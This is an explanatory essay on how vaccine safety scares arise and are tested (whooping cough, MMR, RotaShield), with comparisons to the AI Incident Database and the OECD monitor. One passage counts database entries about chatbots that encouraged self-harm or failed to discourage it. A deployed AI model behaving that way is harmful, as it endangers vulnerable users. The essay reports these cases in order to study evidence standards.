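# Vaccine safety scares and claims of harm from AI: how unverified reports spread and what evidence standards would test them

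## Adverse events, case series and background rates

A vaccine safety scare is public alarm about an illness that people believe a vaccine has caused. The best known of recent decades followed a 1998 paper suggesting a link between autism and the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella. Some vaccine alarms have proved true, but in the first weeks they are hard to tell from false ones, because both begin with a few sick people who had recently had the same injection. Claims that artificial intelligence (AI) systems have harmed people now reach the public in much the same way, through a few striking cases, mostly from the news, with no count of the people who used the same system without harm. Epidemiologists, who study patterns of illness in whole populations, have long studied what such cases can establish, and their terms fit AI reasonably well.

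### Events, effects and study designs

An adverse event is something bad that happens to a person after exposure to a product, whether or not the product caused it. An adverse effect is an adverse event that the product caused. Babies in the United States receive millions of vaccine doses a year, mostly between two and six months old. According to VAERS, the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, this is also when they are at greatest risk of high fevers, seizures and sudden infant death syndrome. Some babies will therefore have a seizure within days of an injection by coincidence.

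Each of those seizures is an adverse event, but it is much harder to tell whether any of them is an adverse effect, and examining the individual baby seldom settles the question. The infectious disease specialist Paul Offit holds that tying a death to a vaccine requires autopsy reports and medical records that exclude other causes, according to Kathleen Hall Jamieson's preface to Morris's *The Complementary Components of the U.S. Vaccine Safety Monitoring System* (2025). Few reports include such evidence, so researchers usually need to compare groups of people. The common study designs differ in whether they include a comparison and how fair it is.

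| Design | What researchers do | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Case report | Describe one person who fell ill after exposure | That the illness followed the exposure at least once |
| Case series | Describe several people with the same exposure and outcome, with no comparison group | What the illness looks like, and that there may be something to check |
| Case-control study | Take people with and without the illness and compare their past exposure | Whether exposure is commoner among the sick, even when the illness is rare |
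| Cohort study | Follow people with and without the exposure | Whether illness is commoner among the exposed, and by how much |
| Randomised trial | Let chance decide who gets the product, then compare the groups | Whether the product causes the difference, if the illness is common enough |

In cohort and case-control studies, people who take a product may differ from people who don't in age, health or other ways, and those differences may account for the illness. Randomisation removes this problem, but trials are too small to reliably detect modest increases in rare illnesses. Morris, a biostatistician at the University of Pennsylvania, gives figures for a trial with 20,000 people in each group. If an illness affects 1 person in 1,000, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting a 2.2-fold increase. If it affects 1 in 10,000, the risk would have to rise more than sevenfold for the trial to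 detect the increase reliably, and at 1 in 100,000, more than fiftyfold. Detecting a doubling of a 1-in-10,000 illness would take more than 250,000 people per group.

A vaccine can pass honestly conducted trials and still cause a rare harm that becomes apparent only after millions of people have received it. Regulators therefore keep collecting reports after approval, and a case series, despite its faults, may be the first sign of a real injury.

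### How a harmless product produces cases

Suppose a million people receive a new vaccine, and an illness that the vaccine does not cause strikes 10 in every 100,000 people a year. About 100 of the vaccinated people will get the illness over the year, including about 8 in the month after their injection. A doctor who hears of all eight could write an accurate report in which every patient fell ill within weeks of vaccination, even though the vaccine caused none of the cases. Longer interviews or better medical notes would not reveal this, because the missing information is about people outside the series.

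The doctor lacks two numbers, the exposure and the background rate. Exposure is how many people used a product, or how much they used it, which here is a million people. The background rate is how often the outcome occurs in people without the exposure, which here is 10 per 100,000 a year. Together they give an expected 8.3 cases for the month. The observed-to-expected ratio is the number of cases investigators found among exposed people divided by that expected number. Eight cases would give a ratio of about 1. Twelve would give 1.4, but chance alone would produce twelve or more about one time in seven. Sixteen would give 1.9, and chance alone would produce sixteen or more only about one time in 85, so sixteen cases would deserve a serious look.

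All of this assumes that investigators found every case. Suppose the vaccine doubles the risk, so that about 17 people fall ill in the month, but doctors report only a quarter of them. Investigators would see 4 cases against an expected 8 and might well conclude that the vaccine had not raised the risk. Investigators can also overcount if they have no case definition. This is a set of written criteria, fixed before counting, for what counts as a case and how certain it is. Without one, milder and vaguer complaints get counted, while the background rate still covers only the strict diagnosis.

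The timing of events in a collection of reports depends heavily on what people choose to report, though many people find timing more persuasive than ratios. Morris cites an analysis in which 45% of the events in VAERS had occurred on the day of vaccination and 92.5% within two weeks. Reports of sunburn and toothache also cluster just after the injection. People may connect a toothache to a vaccine they had the day before, but hardly anyone would connect it to one they had three months earlier.

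Individual cases sometimes provide better evidence through rechallenge, which means exposing a person again after recovery to see whether the problem returns. A rash that clears up and comes back with each dose is much stronger evidence that the product caused it than a single rash is. Rechallenge can't be used for an injury that never heals, and doctors can't ethically try it for a dangerous one.

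Safety researchers use the word "signal" for a pattern in reports that justifies investigation but does not establish cause. Morris calls signals "hypotheses of harm".

### The scare sequence

Some vaccine scares have run through the same five steps, which make up the scare sequence:

1. A doctor or researcher describes a small set of cases with no comparison group.
2. Someone announces the suspected harm to the public before anybody has tested it.
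3. The press and campaigners spread the claim widely, and more people come forward with similar stories.
4. Controlled studies look for the harm and do not find it.
5. Many people go on believing in the harm anyway.

Steps one to three also occur when a claim is true. Someone has to notice a harm before anyone can run a controlled study of it, and a doctor who notices one has good reason to warn people early. An observer at step three therefore can't tell from the sequence whether the claim is false.

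Myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, is an example of a safety signal that turned out to be real. In 2021, VAERS contained reports of myocarditis after mRNA vaccination against COVID-19, along with reports of toothache and abnormal dreams. That June, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) added a warning to the vaccines' labels. Researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) combined the reports with medical-record data and clinical review, and judged the evidence from American and foreign monitoring systems sufficient to conclude that the vaccines caused myocarditis. The risk was mainly to adolescents and young adults, particularly males after a second dose.

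Step four therefore matters most, but only if someone has carried it out. An untested claim has not been disproved, and a study too small to detect a rare harm does not rule it out.

Publicity can also produce what looks like new evidence by increasing the number of reports without any increase in harm, an effect called stimulated reporting. After the COVID-19 vaccines arrived, Google searches for "VAERS", the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, rose nearly a hundredfold. Morris cites a study which found that nearly half of all VAERS reports since 1990 were filed in 2021. Reports of almost every kind of event rose sharply, including sunburn. Some of that increase came from the enormous number of doses given, and a count of reports alone cannot separate the effect of more doses from the effect of publicity.

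### What VAERS collects

The CDC and the FDA have run VAERS together since 1990. It is a passive system, meaning its staff wait for reports rather than look for cases. Patients, relatives, doctors and manufacturers can file reports, and the law requires health workers and manufacturers to report certain events. The aim, according to VAERS (2025), is to detect when a vaccine, or a single manufacturing lot of it, has a higher than expected rate of events. A very low threshold for accepting reports suits that purpose. The staff accept reports without proof of cause, and the CDC's *Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* page encourages vaccine providers to report significant health problems even when they are unsure whether the vaccine was responsible.

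VAERS entries are unconfirmed reports. Staff request medical records, death certificates or autopsy reports for only some of the cases they deem serious, and they rarely follow up on non-serious ones. Even if every report were accurate, the reports would include no unvaccinated people for comparison. The public database also lacks background rates (Congressional Research Service, 2025), so anyone who needs the number of events expected without vaccination has to get it from another source.

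People often try to correct for underreporting by multiplying the number of VAERS reports by 100, on the grounds that fewer than 1% of adverse events are reported. Morris traced that figure to a general remark in a 2010 report about adverse events that included sore arms and other trivial reactions. A comparison with medical records estimated that between 13% and 76% of cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a serious nerve disorder, were reported to VAERS, depending on the vaccine. A more basic problem is that the multiplication treats every report as an injury that the vaccine caused.

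Even the number of rows in the files can be misleading. Since May 2025 the public data have included follow-up reports about the same patient and dose, which made the files larger without adding new adverse events.

VAERS is still useful because it covers the whole country, can pick up very rare events, and lets outsiders inspect the data. The CDC tests its signals in other systems, mainly the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which uses electronic health records to check whether an illness is more frequent after vaccination. Reporting systems for medicines have much the same limits. *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (2026) lists underreporting, a lack of appropriate controls, and little information on exposure.

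### The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor

AI has nothing like the Vaccine Safety Datalink. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommended adverse event reporting for AI, and a few laws now require developers to report the most serious incidents to the authorities. But the public record comes from something closer to VAERS, with reports from journalists instead of doctors and patients. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls reports by the public, the press and watchdog groups "citizen reporting". Its survey found only two organisations actively collecting AI incidents this way.

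An AI incident is an event in which an AI system is alleged or found to have caused harm, though definitions vary between databases and laws. The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, also includes near misses. Its editors do not rule on whether every claim is true. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in their *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. They favour court filings and regulators' notices where these exist, but most of the material is news coverage, so many entry titles contain "reportedly" or "allegedly". Editors must judge causation from documents about a single event, with no comparison group. After reviewing more than 750 incidents, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*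 that some uncertainty in incident reporting is unavoidable, including over the cause and extent of harm.

The database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). In Booth's *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (2026), Daniel Atherton, one of the database's editors, says the rise partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI, which is the same problem as stimulated reporting. He also thinks the news captures only a fraction of the harm people experience. The editors' searches affect the totals too. Many of the 109 entries for February to April 2026 in Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) concern older events, because he had been searching Balkan and south-eastern European news for incidents the database had missed. One was a fake video of the Croatian footballer Luka Modrić from 2023.

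The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a larger and mostly automatic monitor. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the process starts with a news service that handles over 150,000 articles a day. Language models sort the AI-related events into incidents, where harm occurred, and hazards, where it plausibly could have. The OECD does not independently verify the articles. Coverage that appears more than four days after an event is likely to be entered as a separate event, so a story that runs for weeks may count more than once. The monthly figure peaked at 435 in January 2026. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) treats the data as a record of shifting media coverage, which seems right.

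An incident database entry may also represent something other than a single case. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the AI Incident Database for entries about chatbots that had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found twelve for 2025. Six concerned individual people, three reported safety tests, and three were composites drawn from broader material, such as a company's statement about its users. The researchers estimated that the twelve entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm.

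A rising count can therefore mean that AI systems are doing more harm per use, that more people are using them, or that journalists and editors are catching a larger share of incidents. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that the databases alone cannot separate these explanations. They also describe how easily readers can mistake a count of database entries for research. In early 2026 the AI Incident Database published a blog post calling fraud that uses deepfakes (synthetic imitations of real people) "a default business model". Four days later the Guardian ran a story on the post with "study finds" in the headline.

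Self-driving cars are the main exception. Companies that test them on California's public roads must report collisions to the state, which also has records of the miles driven, so Abraham and colleagues could use a rate of collisions per mile. Mengesha and colleagues found that for most other AI harms, figures on use either do not exist or are not public.

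## Whooping cough vaccine in 1974 and MMR in 1998: two scares

The British alarm over whooping cough vaccine came a generation before the one over MMR and involved no fraud. The doctor at its centre believed what he published and supported routine vaccination throughout. The alarm still went through all five steps of the scare sequence, and the fourth, the controlled studies, took about thirty years.

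### Thirty-six children in London

On 26 October 1973 John Wilson, a neurologist at the children's hospital in Great Ormond Street, told a medical meeting about 36 children his hospital had seen over 11 years. He believed that the whooping cough (pertussis) vaccine had damaged their nervous systems. British babies received that vaccine in a combined shot, DTP, which also protected against diphtheria and tetanus. Kulenkampff, Schwartzman and Wilson published the cases in January 1974 as *Neurological complications of pertussis inoculation*. Two of the children had died, four had recovered, and most of the rest had epilepsy, intellectual disability or both. Doctors had described isolated cases since 1933 (Deer 1998, *The Vanishing Victims*), but nobody had reported so many together.

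The 1974 paper based its argument on timing. The illnesses clustered in the first 24 hours after the injection, which, according to the abstract, "suggests a causal rather than a coincidental relation". This is stronger evidence than a list of cases, because coincidental illnesses ought to be spread evenly over the days. But it holds only if the timing didn't affect which children were included, and it probably had a large effect. Doctors had referred most of the children months or years after the illness, and the hospital counted them because somebody already suspected the vaccine. The series left out several children who had screamed and run a fever but then recovered. Twelve of the children it included had shown warning signs, such as convulsions, before the injection, according to Prabhu (2025), in *The 1970s whooping cough vaccine scare*. The study had no comparison group.

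A famous referral hospital could have collected its 36 cases through coincidence, even if the vaccine had been harmless. Deer estimates that about 200 babies and infants a week in Britain developed brain disorders of this general kind, and that 6% of these would begin within seven days of an injection by chance. That makes 12 a week, or nearly 7,000 over the 11 years in which the hospital collected its cases. Some of the 36 might still have been real vaccine injuries.

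In April 1974 the television programme *This Week* devoted half an hour to the subject, with a caption putting the toll at about 100 brain-damaged children a year. Wilson told viewers he was convinced of the link and had seen around 80 such patients. Many parents were ready to believe him. Thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects, was a recent memory, and two mothers had already founded the Association of Parents of Vaccine Damaged Children in 1973. Both blamed polio vaccine for their children's disabilities. According to Millward's *A Disability Act?* (2016), the association focused on whooping cough because about two-thirds of its members blamed that vaccine and there was a growing medical literature to cite.

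Before the broadcast, about 80% of British children received the vaccine. By 1978 the figure had fallen to 31% according to Deer, or 30% according to Prabhu. In a 1977 *Times* survey, 47 of 97 family doctors said they would not recommend the vaccine unless a parent asked for it. The government's vaccination advisers urged ministers to run a publicity campaign, but in February 1977 the ministers decided to wait for firmer evidence of safety. Waiting carried its own risk, because more unprotected babies were born every week.

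The epidemic of 1977 to 1979 brought more than 102,500 reported cases. Prabhu puts the deaths at about 36, while *Pertussis Vaccine, Unfairly Maligned* gives 32. Whooping cough can itself injure the brain, through bleeding and lack of oxygen during coughing fits. Deer counts at least 17 children who suffered brain damage from the epidemic. Another epidemic followed in 1982. By 1992, vaccine uptake had risen to 92%.

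### One injury in 310,000

In 1976 researchers led by the epidemiologist David Miller began the National Childhood Encephalopathy Study. Encephalopathy is a general term for illness that disrupts how the brain works. The researchers asked hospitals across Britain to report young children admitted with serious neurological illness, matched each child with two healthy ones, and compared how many in each group had recently received the whooping cough vaccine. Of the first 1,000 sick children, 35 had received it in the week before they fell ill. The team estimated that the vaccine caused one extra acute illness for every 110,000 injections and one case of lasting damage for every 310,000.

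The government published these figures in 1981, along with a second estimate of one case of damage or death per 155,000 injections. A panel of six doctors based the second estimate on notes on 229 children, most of whom the parents' association had put forward using a questionnaire headed "Adverse Reactions to Vaccines". This was another case series divided by the number of injections, and stimulated reporting had probably inflated the number of cases. Miller's study deserved to be taken seriously because it had controls, and for years it was the only controlled study that pointed to a link.

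The estimate of lasting damage in Miller's study rested on only seven children, by Deer's account. In 1988 an English judge, Murray Stuart-Smith, was hearing a test case against the vaccine's manufacturer that depended largely on whether the study was sound, and he ordered the hospital to produce the children's notes. One child had Reye's syndrome, which vaccines don't cause, three had viral infections, and the records of the other three showed that they were normal. After 63 days of hearings, Stuart-Smith ruled that the plaintiff had not shown, on the balance of probability, that the vaccine could cause permanent brain damage.

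By 1988 Wilson himself stood by only 12 of the cases in his series. He accepted that eight had no connection with the vaccine and that 15 had a reasonable alternative cause. Two of the original patients were identical twins with an inherited brain disease, and Deer found that neither had received whooping cough vaccine.

Parents' memories were also part of the evidence in court. Johnnie Kinnear's mother testified that he had his first fit seven hours after an injection in February 1971, and that severe seizures then continued daily for months. A hospital record from five months after the injection described a fit four days earlier that had come "without warning". His own barristers gave up the case. A parent can misremember a date without lying, because years of looking for a reason can change the memory. The 1974 series depended heavily on such dates.

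Miller, Madge and colleagues (1993), in *Pertussis immunisation and serious acute neurological illnesses in children*, traced over 80% of the original children about ten years later. Among those who had died or had lasting problems, they still found a link to recent DTP vaccination, with a relative risk of 5.5 compared with the healthy controls (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 23.7). The interval excludes 1, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the result rested on 12 vaccinated children. Miller and colleagues called that number "statistically vulnerable" and could not exclude other causes.

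American experts were also divided. ACIP's *Prevention of Pertussis, Tetanus, and Diphtheria with Vaccines in the United States* records that the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, had concluded that the evidence favoured a causal relation between DTP and acute encephalopathy. When the Institute reviewed Miller's follow-up in 1994, it still found too little evidence to say whether DTP caused chronic damage, except in children who first had a serious acute illness within a week of the injection. In 1990, the paediatrician James Cherry had called "pertussis vaccine encephalopathy" a myth, based on three large controlled studies and a reanalysis of Miller's data.

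Harms this rare are very hard to rule out. A later American study covered 218,000 children and found no statistically significant increase in serious neurological illness in the week after vaccination. If each child had three doses and the true rate of lasting damage was 1 in 310,000 doses, the study would have included about two such injuries, too few to detect. A 2006 study that Prabhu cites covered more than two million children, enough for about 20 such injuries on the same assumptions, and found no increased risk of encephalopathy.

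### Mutations in SCN1A

In the same year, geneticists offered an explanation for many of the cases. The SCN1A gene helps to build the channels that let sodium into nerve cells, and certain faults in it cause a severe epilepsy called Dravet syndrome. The syndrome begins in the first year of life, often with a seizure during a fever, in a baby who had seemed healthy, and it leads to intellectual disability. This pattern closely matches what parents had been describing.

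Berkovic, Harkin and colleagues (2006), in *De-novo mutations of the sodium channel gene SCN1A in alleged vaccine encephalopathy*, examined 14 patients whose illness had been blamed on vaccination, from a larger group of 96 patients in Australia and New Zealand with unexplained seizures and encephalopathy. Eleven of the 14 had mutations in SCN1A. Where the researchers could test both parents, neither carried the mutation, so it was new in the child. A healthy family history was therefore much weaker evidence against a genetic cause than it had seemed.

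The result came from only fourteen patients, none of them Wilson's, but it is persuasive because it can also explain the timing of the seizures. The old whole-cell whooping cough vaccine often caused fever and occasionally caused convulsions, and a fever can set off the first seizure in a baby who already has Dravet syndrome. McIntosh, McMahon and colleagues followed this up in 40 patients in *Effects of vaccination on onset and outcome of Dravet syndrome*. Patients whose seizures began on the day of vaccination or the day after had their first seizure about eight weeks earlier on average than the others, but their intellectual outcome was no worse.

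So Wilson's cluster in the first 24 hours was probably in part a real effect of the vaccine, which could bring forward the first sign of a disease the child was going to have anyway. A study with controls could also have picked up that shift in timing, and it may be part of what Miller's team found. But Dravet syndrome doesn't explain every seizure after an injection. In *Prevalence of SCN1A-Related Dravet Syndrome among Children Reported with Seizures following Vaccination*, Verbeek, van der Maas and colleagues (2013) reviewed 1,269 Dutch reports and found the syndrome in only a small minority.

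By then, government compensation had given the belief support that had little to do with epidemiology. Britain had set up a compensation scheme in 1979, partly to restore confidence in vaccination, and by 1998 it had made 891 awards, mostly of £10,000. The US Congress created its own scheme in 1986. HHS's *National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program Revision of the Vaccine Injury Table* (1995) quotes members acknowledging in 1986 that some of the money might go to children whose illness had nothing to do with a vaccine. Rosemary Fox, a founder of the British association, admitted to Deer in 1998 that the science behind the link was "hopeless", but she thought the link must exist because the government would not give money away if the vaccine did no harm.

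### Twelve children at the Royal Free Hospital

Millward objects to treating the whooping cough and MMR scares as equivalent, because the first owed so much to thalidomide and the disability politics of the 1970s. That objection is fair as history, but the papers that started the two scares have a lot in common as evidence, and the 1998 paper covered only a third as many children as the 1974 one.

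On 28 February 1998 the *Lancet* published *Ileal-lymphoid-nodular hyperplasia, non-specific colitis, and pervasive developmental disorder in children*, by Andrew Wakefield and 12 colleagues, most of them at the Royal Free Hospital in London. The paper described 12 children aged between three and ten with bowel trouble who had lost skills such as speech after apparently normal development. It reported that nine had a diagnosis of autism and that the parents of eight linked the start of the behavioural problems to the MMR vaccine. In those eight, the first symptoms appeared an average of 6.3 days after the injection, with a range of 1 to 14. Wakefield and his colleagues suggested that they might have found a new syndrome of bowel disease and regression, but wrote that they had not proved an association with the vaccine.

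A careful reader could have seen most of the paper's problems the week it was published. It had no control group. The children had come to a specialist bowel clinic, so one would expect them to have bowel complaints as well as developmental ones. Readers could not tell how many autistic children had neither bowel trouble nor symptoms that began soon after vaccination. The parents had made the link to MMR themselves, and some were recalling events from years before.

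The timing could also easily have arisen by chance. Around nine in ten British children had the vaccine, usually soon after their first birthday, and parents often notice the first signs of autism in the second year. If 600,000 children a year receive MMR, and 1 in 1,000 of them first shows signs of autism at some point in the following twelve months, about 23 children a year would first show signs within two weeks of the injection even with no causal link. Britain had been using MMR for nearly ten years, so Wakefield's eight cases could have come from a pool of more than 200 such children.

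Robert Chen and Frank DeStefano, vaccine safety researchers at the CDC, raised the problems of selection and recall in a commentary in the same issue of the *Lancet*.

At a press conference the hospital held two days before publication, Wakefield said he could not support the combined vaccine until the question was settled, and recommended giving the three components separately. The paper had not compared combined with separate vaccines. Others on the platform continued to recommend MMR, but journalists could now report that doctors disagreed and that parents faced an anxious choice. Coverage peaked about four years later. In December 2001 the prime minister, Tony Blair, declined to say whether his baby son had received MMR, and the story ran for weeks.

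MMR uptake among two-year-olds in England fell from about 92% in the mid-1990s to about 80% in 2003–04, and further in parts of London. The drop was smaller than the one in the 1970s, but measles is so contagious that 80% uptake is well below the level needed to stop outbreaks. Laboratories confirmed 56 measles cases in England and Wales in 1998 and more than 1,300 in 2008.

### The controlled tests

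Researchers began testing the claim almost at once. *Autism and measles, mumps, and rubella vaccine* (Taylor, Miller and colleagues, 1999) identified 498 children with autism in and around north London. Diagnoses had been rising, but they did not jump after Britain introduced MMR in 1988, and developmental regression did not cluster in the months after vaccination.

The best-known test came from Denmark, where national registers record both vaccinations and diagnoses. *A Population-Based Study of Measles, Mumps, and Rubella Vaccination and Autism* (Madsen, Hviid and colleagues, 2002) followed all 537,303 children born there between 1991 and 1998, about 82% of whom had received MMR. After adjustment for age and other differences, the vaccinated children had 0.92 times the unvaccinated children's risk of autistic disorder, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.68 to 1.24. The relative risk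 for other autism spectrum disorders was 0.83. Neither age at vaccination nor time since vaccination made a difference.

An upper limit of 1.24 does not rule out a modest increase, so a second, larger cohort was useful. In *Measles, Mumps, Rubella Vaccination and Autism* (2019), Hviid, Hansen and colleagues followed 657,461 Danish children born between 1999 and 2010, of whom 6,517 were diagnosed with autism. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of diagnosis in vaccinated and unvaccinated children over time, was 0.93, with an interval from 0.85 to 1.02. At the upper limit, MMR would raise the rate by 2%.

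Parents of an autistic child might avoid MMR for their next child, which would put more high-risk children in the unvaccinated group and make the vaccine look safer than it is. Hviid and colleagues looked separately at children with autistic siblings and at children with other risk factors. They found no increase in autism after MMR in any of these groups, and no cluster of diagnoses after vaccination. As far as such data can show, these findings are also evidence against the suggestion that MMR harms a small susceptible minority whose cases would be hidden in an average.

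Japan stopped using MMR in 1993, which allowed a different kind of test. Honda, Shimizu and Rutter (2005), in *No effect of MMR withdrawal on the incidence of autism*, studied one district of Yokohama, where MMR vaccination declined and then stopped. Autism diagnoses kept rising among children born after it stopped, none of whom had received the vaccine. If MMR had caused much of the rise, diagnoses should have levelled off or fallen.

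Wakefield's supporters also argued that measles virus from the vaccine persisted in the bowel and triggered the disorder. In 2002 Uhlmann and colleagues, including Wakefield, reported finding genetic material from measles virus in the bowel tissue of 75 of 91 children with developmental disorders and bowel disease, compared with 5 of 70 controls. If correct, this was strong evidence of something unusual.

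Hornig, Briese and colleagues (2008), in *Lack of Association between Measles Virus Vaccine and Autism with Enteropathy*, tried to repeat the finding using bowel tissue from 25 children with autism and bowel complaints and 13 with bowel complaints only. Three laboratories, including the one behind the original finding, tested the samples without knowing which group they came from. They detected measles virus in one child from each group. The theory also required the vaccine to come first, then the bowel trouble, then the autism, but only 5 of the 25 children with autism had that sequence. A sample of 25 is too small to exclude a rare subtype, but it is plenty for testing a claim about four-fifths of such patients. Since the original laboratory took part, nobody could easily blame the failure to repeat the finding on unfamiliar methods.

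### What investigators found after 2004

By the beginning of 2004, the claim had failed large controlled tests, but only a small circle of people knew of anything wrong with the paper beyond weak evidence. That February Brian Deer, the journalist who had re-examined the whooping cough cases, reported in the *Sunday Times* that Wakefield had been working for a solicitor preparing to sue MMR manufacturers. Britain's Legal Aid Board had provided £55,000 for research, and some of the 12 children were potential claimants. The *Lancet*'s readers had known none of this in 1998, and its editor said he would not have published the part about MMR if he had known.

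Ten of the 12 co-authors retracted the paper's interpretation in March 2004, saying the data had been insufficient to establish a causal link. The rest of the paper was not retracted for another six years. Deer later learned that Wakefield had personally received more than £435,000 in fees from the legal aid fund, and that in 1997 he had applied for a patent covering a possible alternative measles vaccine.

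The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, found in January 2010, after a long inquiry, that Wakefield had acted dishonestly. The *Lancet* retracted the whole paper days later. Its editors cited in particular the paper's false statements that doctors had referred the children consecutively, as an ordinary run of patients, and that an ethics committee had approved the investigations. That May, the council struck Wakefield and his senior colleague John Walker-Smith off the medical register. The High Court overturned the decision against Walker-Smith in 2012 because the council panel's reasoning had been inadequate.

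The most serious allegations came last. In *How the case against the MMR vaccine was fixed*, published in the *British Medical Journal* in January 2011, Deer compared the paper with the children's medical records:

- Five of the 12 children had shown developmental problems before vaccination, although the paper described all 12 as previously normal.
- Three of the nine children with reported regressive autism had no autism diagnosis at all.
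- In some cases symptoms that the paper placed within days of the injection had begun months later.
- Eleven families, not eight, had blamed MMR at the hospital. The three left out had all given intervals of months, and without them the longest interval in the paper was 14 days.

The last of these directly affects the 6.3-day average. Eight short intervals from eight families look like a pattern, but restoring three intervals of several months removes most of it. The journal's editors called the paper fraudulent, but Wakefield has denied any fraud.

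No reviewer in 1998 could have found these discrepancies from the manuscript, because the records were confidential. A rule requiring authors to disclose their funding and how they had recruited patients would have revealed some of them. But reviewers and reporters did not need the records to see that 12 selected children could not justify advice to stop using a vaccine. The Danish results would have been the same if the paper had been honest, so the case against the link does not depend on the fraud having been exposed. The whooping cough series involved no dishonesty, and it did more damage to vaccination in Britain than the MMR paper did.

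### Belief and official statements since 2024

In a 2024 Gallup poll, 13% of American adults said certain vaccines cause autism in children, up from 6% in 2015. Another 51% were unsure. Researchers have offered various reasons why beliefs like this outlast the evidence for them, but since late 2025 the US government has also been raising doubts about vaccine safety.

In November 2025 the CDC rewrote its web page on vaccines and autism. The old page had said unequivocally that studies show "no link", and the change stunned the agency's scientists, according to National Memo's *Kennedy Violates Agreement On CDC Vaccine Guidance, Putting Millions At Risk* (2025). Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a long-standing critic of vaccines, had agreed with a senator before his confirmation that the existing statement would stay. The new page kept the heading "Vaccines do not cause autism"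 but added an asterisk and a note saying it remained because of that agreement. Beneath the heading, the page described the same statement as "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that "studies have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism". That explanation was still there in July 2026, when Pezzulo (2026) quoted it in *Let's Talk About the CDC's Warning on Vaccine Safety*.

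No study could meet that standard if it is taken literally. A study can limit how large an effect could be, as the second Danish cohort did with its 2%, but it can't show that the effect is exactly zero. The wording is more defensible in referring to infant vaccines, because children usually receive MMR after their first birthday, so the MMR studies don't directly cover the earlier injections. As ACIP notes, the Institute of Medicine once judged the evidence inadequate to accept or reject a link between autism and the newer, acellular whooping cough vaccines. That judgement reflected a lack of studies, and more have appeared since. *Aluminum-Adsorbed Vaccines and Chronic Diseases in Childhood* (Andersson and colleagues, 2025) followed about 1.2 million Danish children and found no increase in autism with the amount of aluminium they had received by the age of two from vaccines, including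 whooping cough vaccine.

On 10 August 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order to reduce the number of vaccines recommended for children. The order does not directly mention autism, but *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reports that Trump publicly blamed the shots for the rise in cases. The White House did not answer the reporters' questions about which research he was relying on or which vaccines he meant. Kennedy had promised to identify the cause of the rise in diagnoses. His project had taken more than a year and cost millions of dollars, but he had missed his deadline and produced no evidence against vaccines. Outside scientists could not examine the project's methods. Helen Tager-Flusberg, a psychologist who runs the Coalition of Autism Scientists, told Seitz and Armour that it was about the most closed project she had ever heard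 of.

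## Rotavirus vaccine in 1999 and AstraZeneca's in 2021: alarms that proved right

In July 1999, American health officials halted the use of a new rotavirus vaccine for infants because of 15 case reports. They had no finished controlled study. Wakefield's MMR paper, printed in the *Lancet* less than a year and a half earlier, had described a similar number of cases, 12 children. By October, the officials could show that they had been right to halt the vaccine.

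### Fifteen infants with a blocked bowel

The vaccine, RotaShield, protected against rotavirus, the most common cause of severe gastroenteritis in young children. In trials before the FDA licensed it in August 1998, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants and one of 4,633 controls developed intussusception, according to CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*. In this condition, one segment of the bowel folds into the next and can block it. Chance could easily explain the difference between the groups, but three of the five vaccinated infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose, so the label listed intussusception as a possible reaction, with a request that doctors report any cases.

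VAERS, the American reporting system, received ten reports of intussusception after rotavirus vaccination between 18 December 1998 and 2 June 1999. CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception* records that the system had received four reports of intussusception involving any other vaccine in the previous eight years. Investigators began work in late May and had 15 cases by 7 July, all confirmed by medical imaging. Eight of the infants needed surgery, and all 15 recovered.

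The best evidence in these reports was the time between dose and illness. Twelve of the 15 infants fell ill three to seven days after a dose, and none fell ill sooner. Coincidental events in VAERS tend to cluster on the day of vaccination, so coincidence does not easily explain this pattern. The delay fits a live oral vaccine, because the virus needs a few days to multiply in the bowel.

The observed-to-expected ratio, however, looked reassuring. Before the vaccine existed, New York hospitals admitted 51 infants with intussusception per 100,000 a year. American doctors had given about 1.5 million doses by June, and counting one week after each dose gives about 28,800 years of infant life. At the pre-vaccine rate, 14.7 cases would be expected in that time by coincidence. VAERS had 11 among infants vaccinated by then, a ratio of about 0.75. A naive reading would be that the vaccine protected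 against intussusception.

The ratio was too low partly because doctors had not reported most of the cases, and partly because the expected number was too high. The New York rate is an average over the whole first year of life, but intussusception is naturally most common between four and ten months, and half the infants in the reports were three months old or younger. The CDC's staff knew about the underreporting and were not reassured by the low ratio.

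So the CDC studied populations in which researchers could look for every case. At Kaiser Permanente, a health care organisation in northern California, the rate in the week after a dose was 314 per 100,000 infant-years, against 45 in unvaccinated infants. The higher rate was based on a single infant, and the 95% confidence interval for the adjusted relative risk ran from 0.7 to 50. Minnesota's health department found three cases within a week of a dose, a rate of 292. Either result could have been due to chance. But the rates in the two separate populations were nearly the same, about six times the background rate, and both results fit the timing of the cases in VAERS.

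On 16 July the CDC recommended postponing RotaShield until November. The rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country, so American infants would lose little protection while the larger studies finished. The CDC said in its report that the evidence suggested a causal link but did not establish one, and noted in its press release that unvaccinated infants get intussusception too.

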